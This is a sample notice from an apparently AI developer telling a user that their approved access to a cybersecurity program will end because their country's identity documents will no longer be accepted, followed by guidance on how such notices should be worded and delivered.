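> From 30 May 2027, we will not accept identity documents from [country] for approved access to our cybersecurity program. You verified your identity with one of these documents, so your approved access will end on that date unless you send us a valid ID or residence permit from another country, or your employer completes our business check. We are making this change because our supplier can no longer check these documents reliably. No law requires it and no government asked for it. We have found no misuse on your account, and you may show this notice to an employer or client. If you think we have made a mistake, you can appeal by replying to this message by 1 September 2027. Someone who did not work on this decision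 will review your case and send you a reasoned answer within 14 days. If you appeal by 30 May, you will keep your access until you receive that answer. You can still use our ordinary products with standard safeguards, and you can open and export all your earlier work. If you cancel your subscription because of this change, we will refund the unused part. We will review this rule by 30 November 2027 and write to you if we can accept these documents again.

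The developer should send the notice in the language the user has chosen for the service. If the rule depends on location, the notice should also include the country where the developer believes the user is, and instructions for correcting an error. If the reason is a legal order, the developer should name the order where the law allows, and tell users whether they can apply for a licence or exemption.
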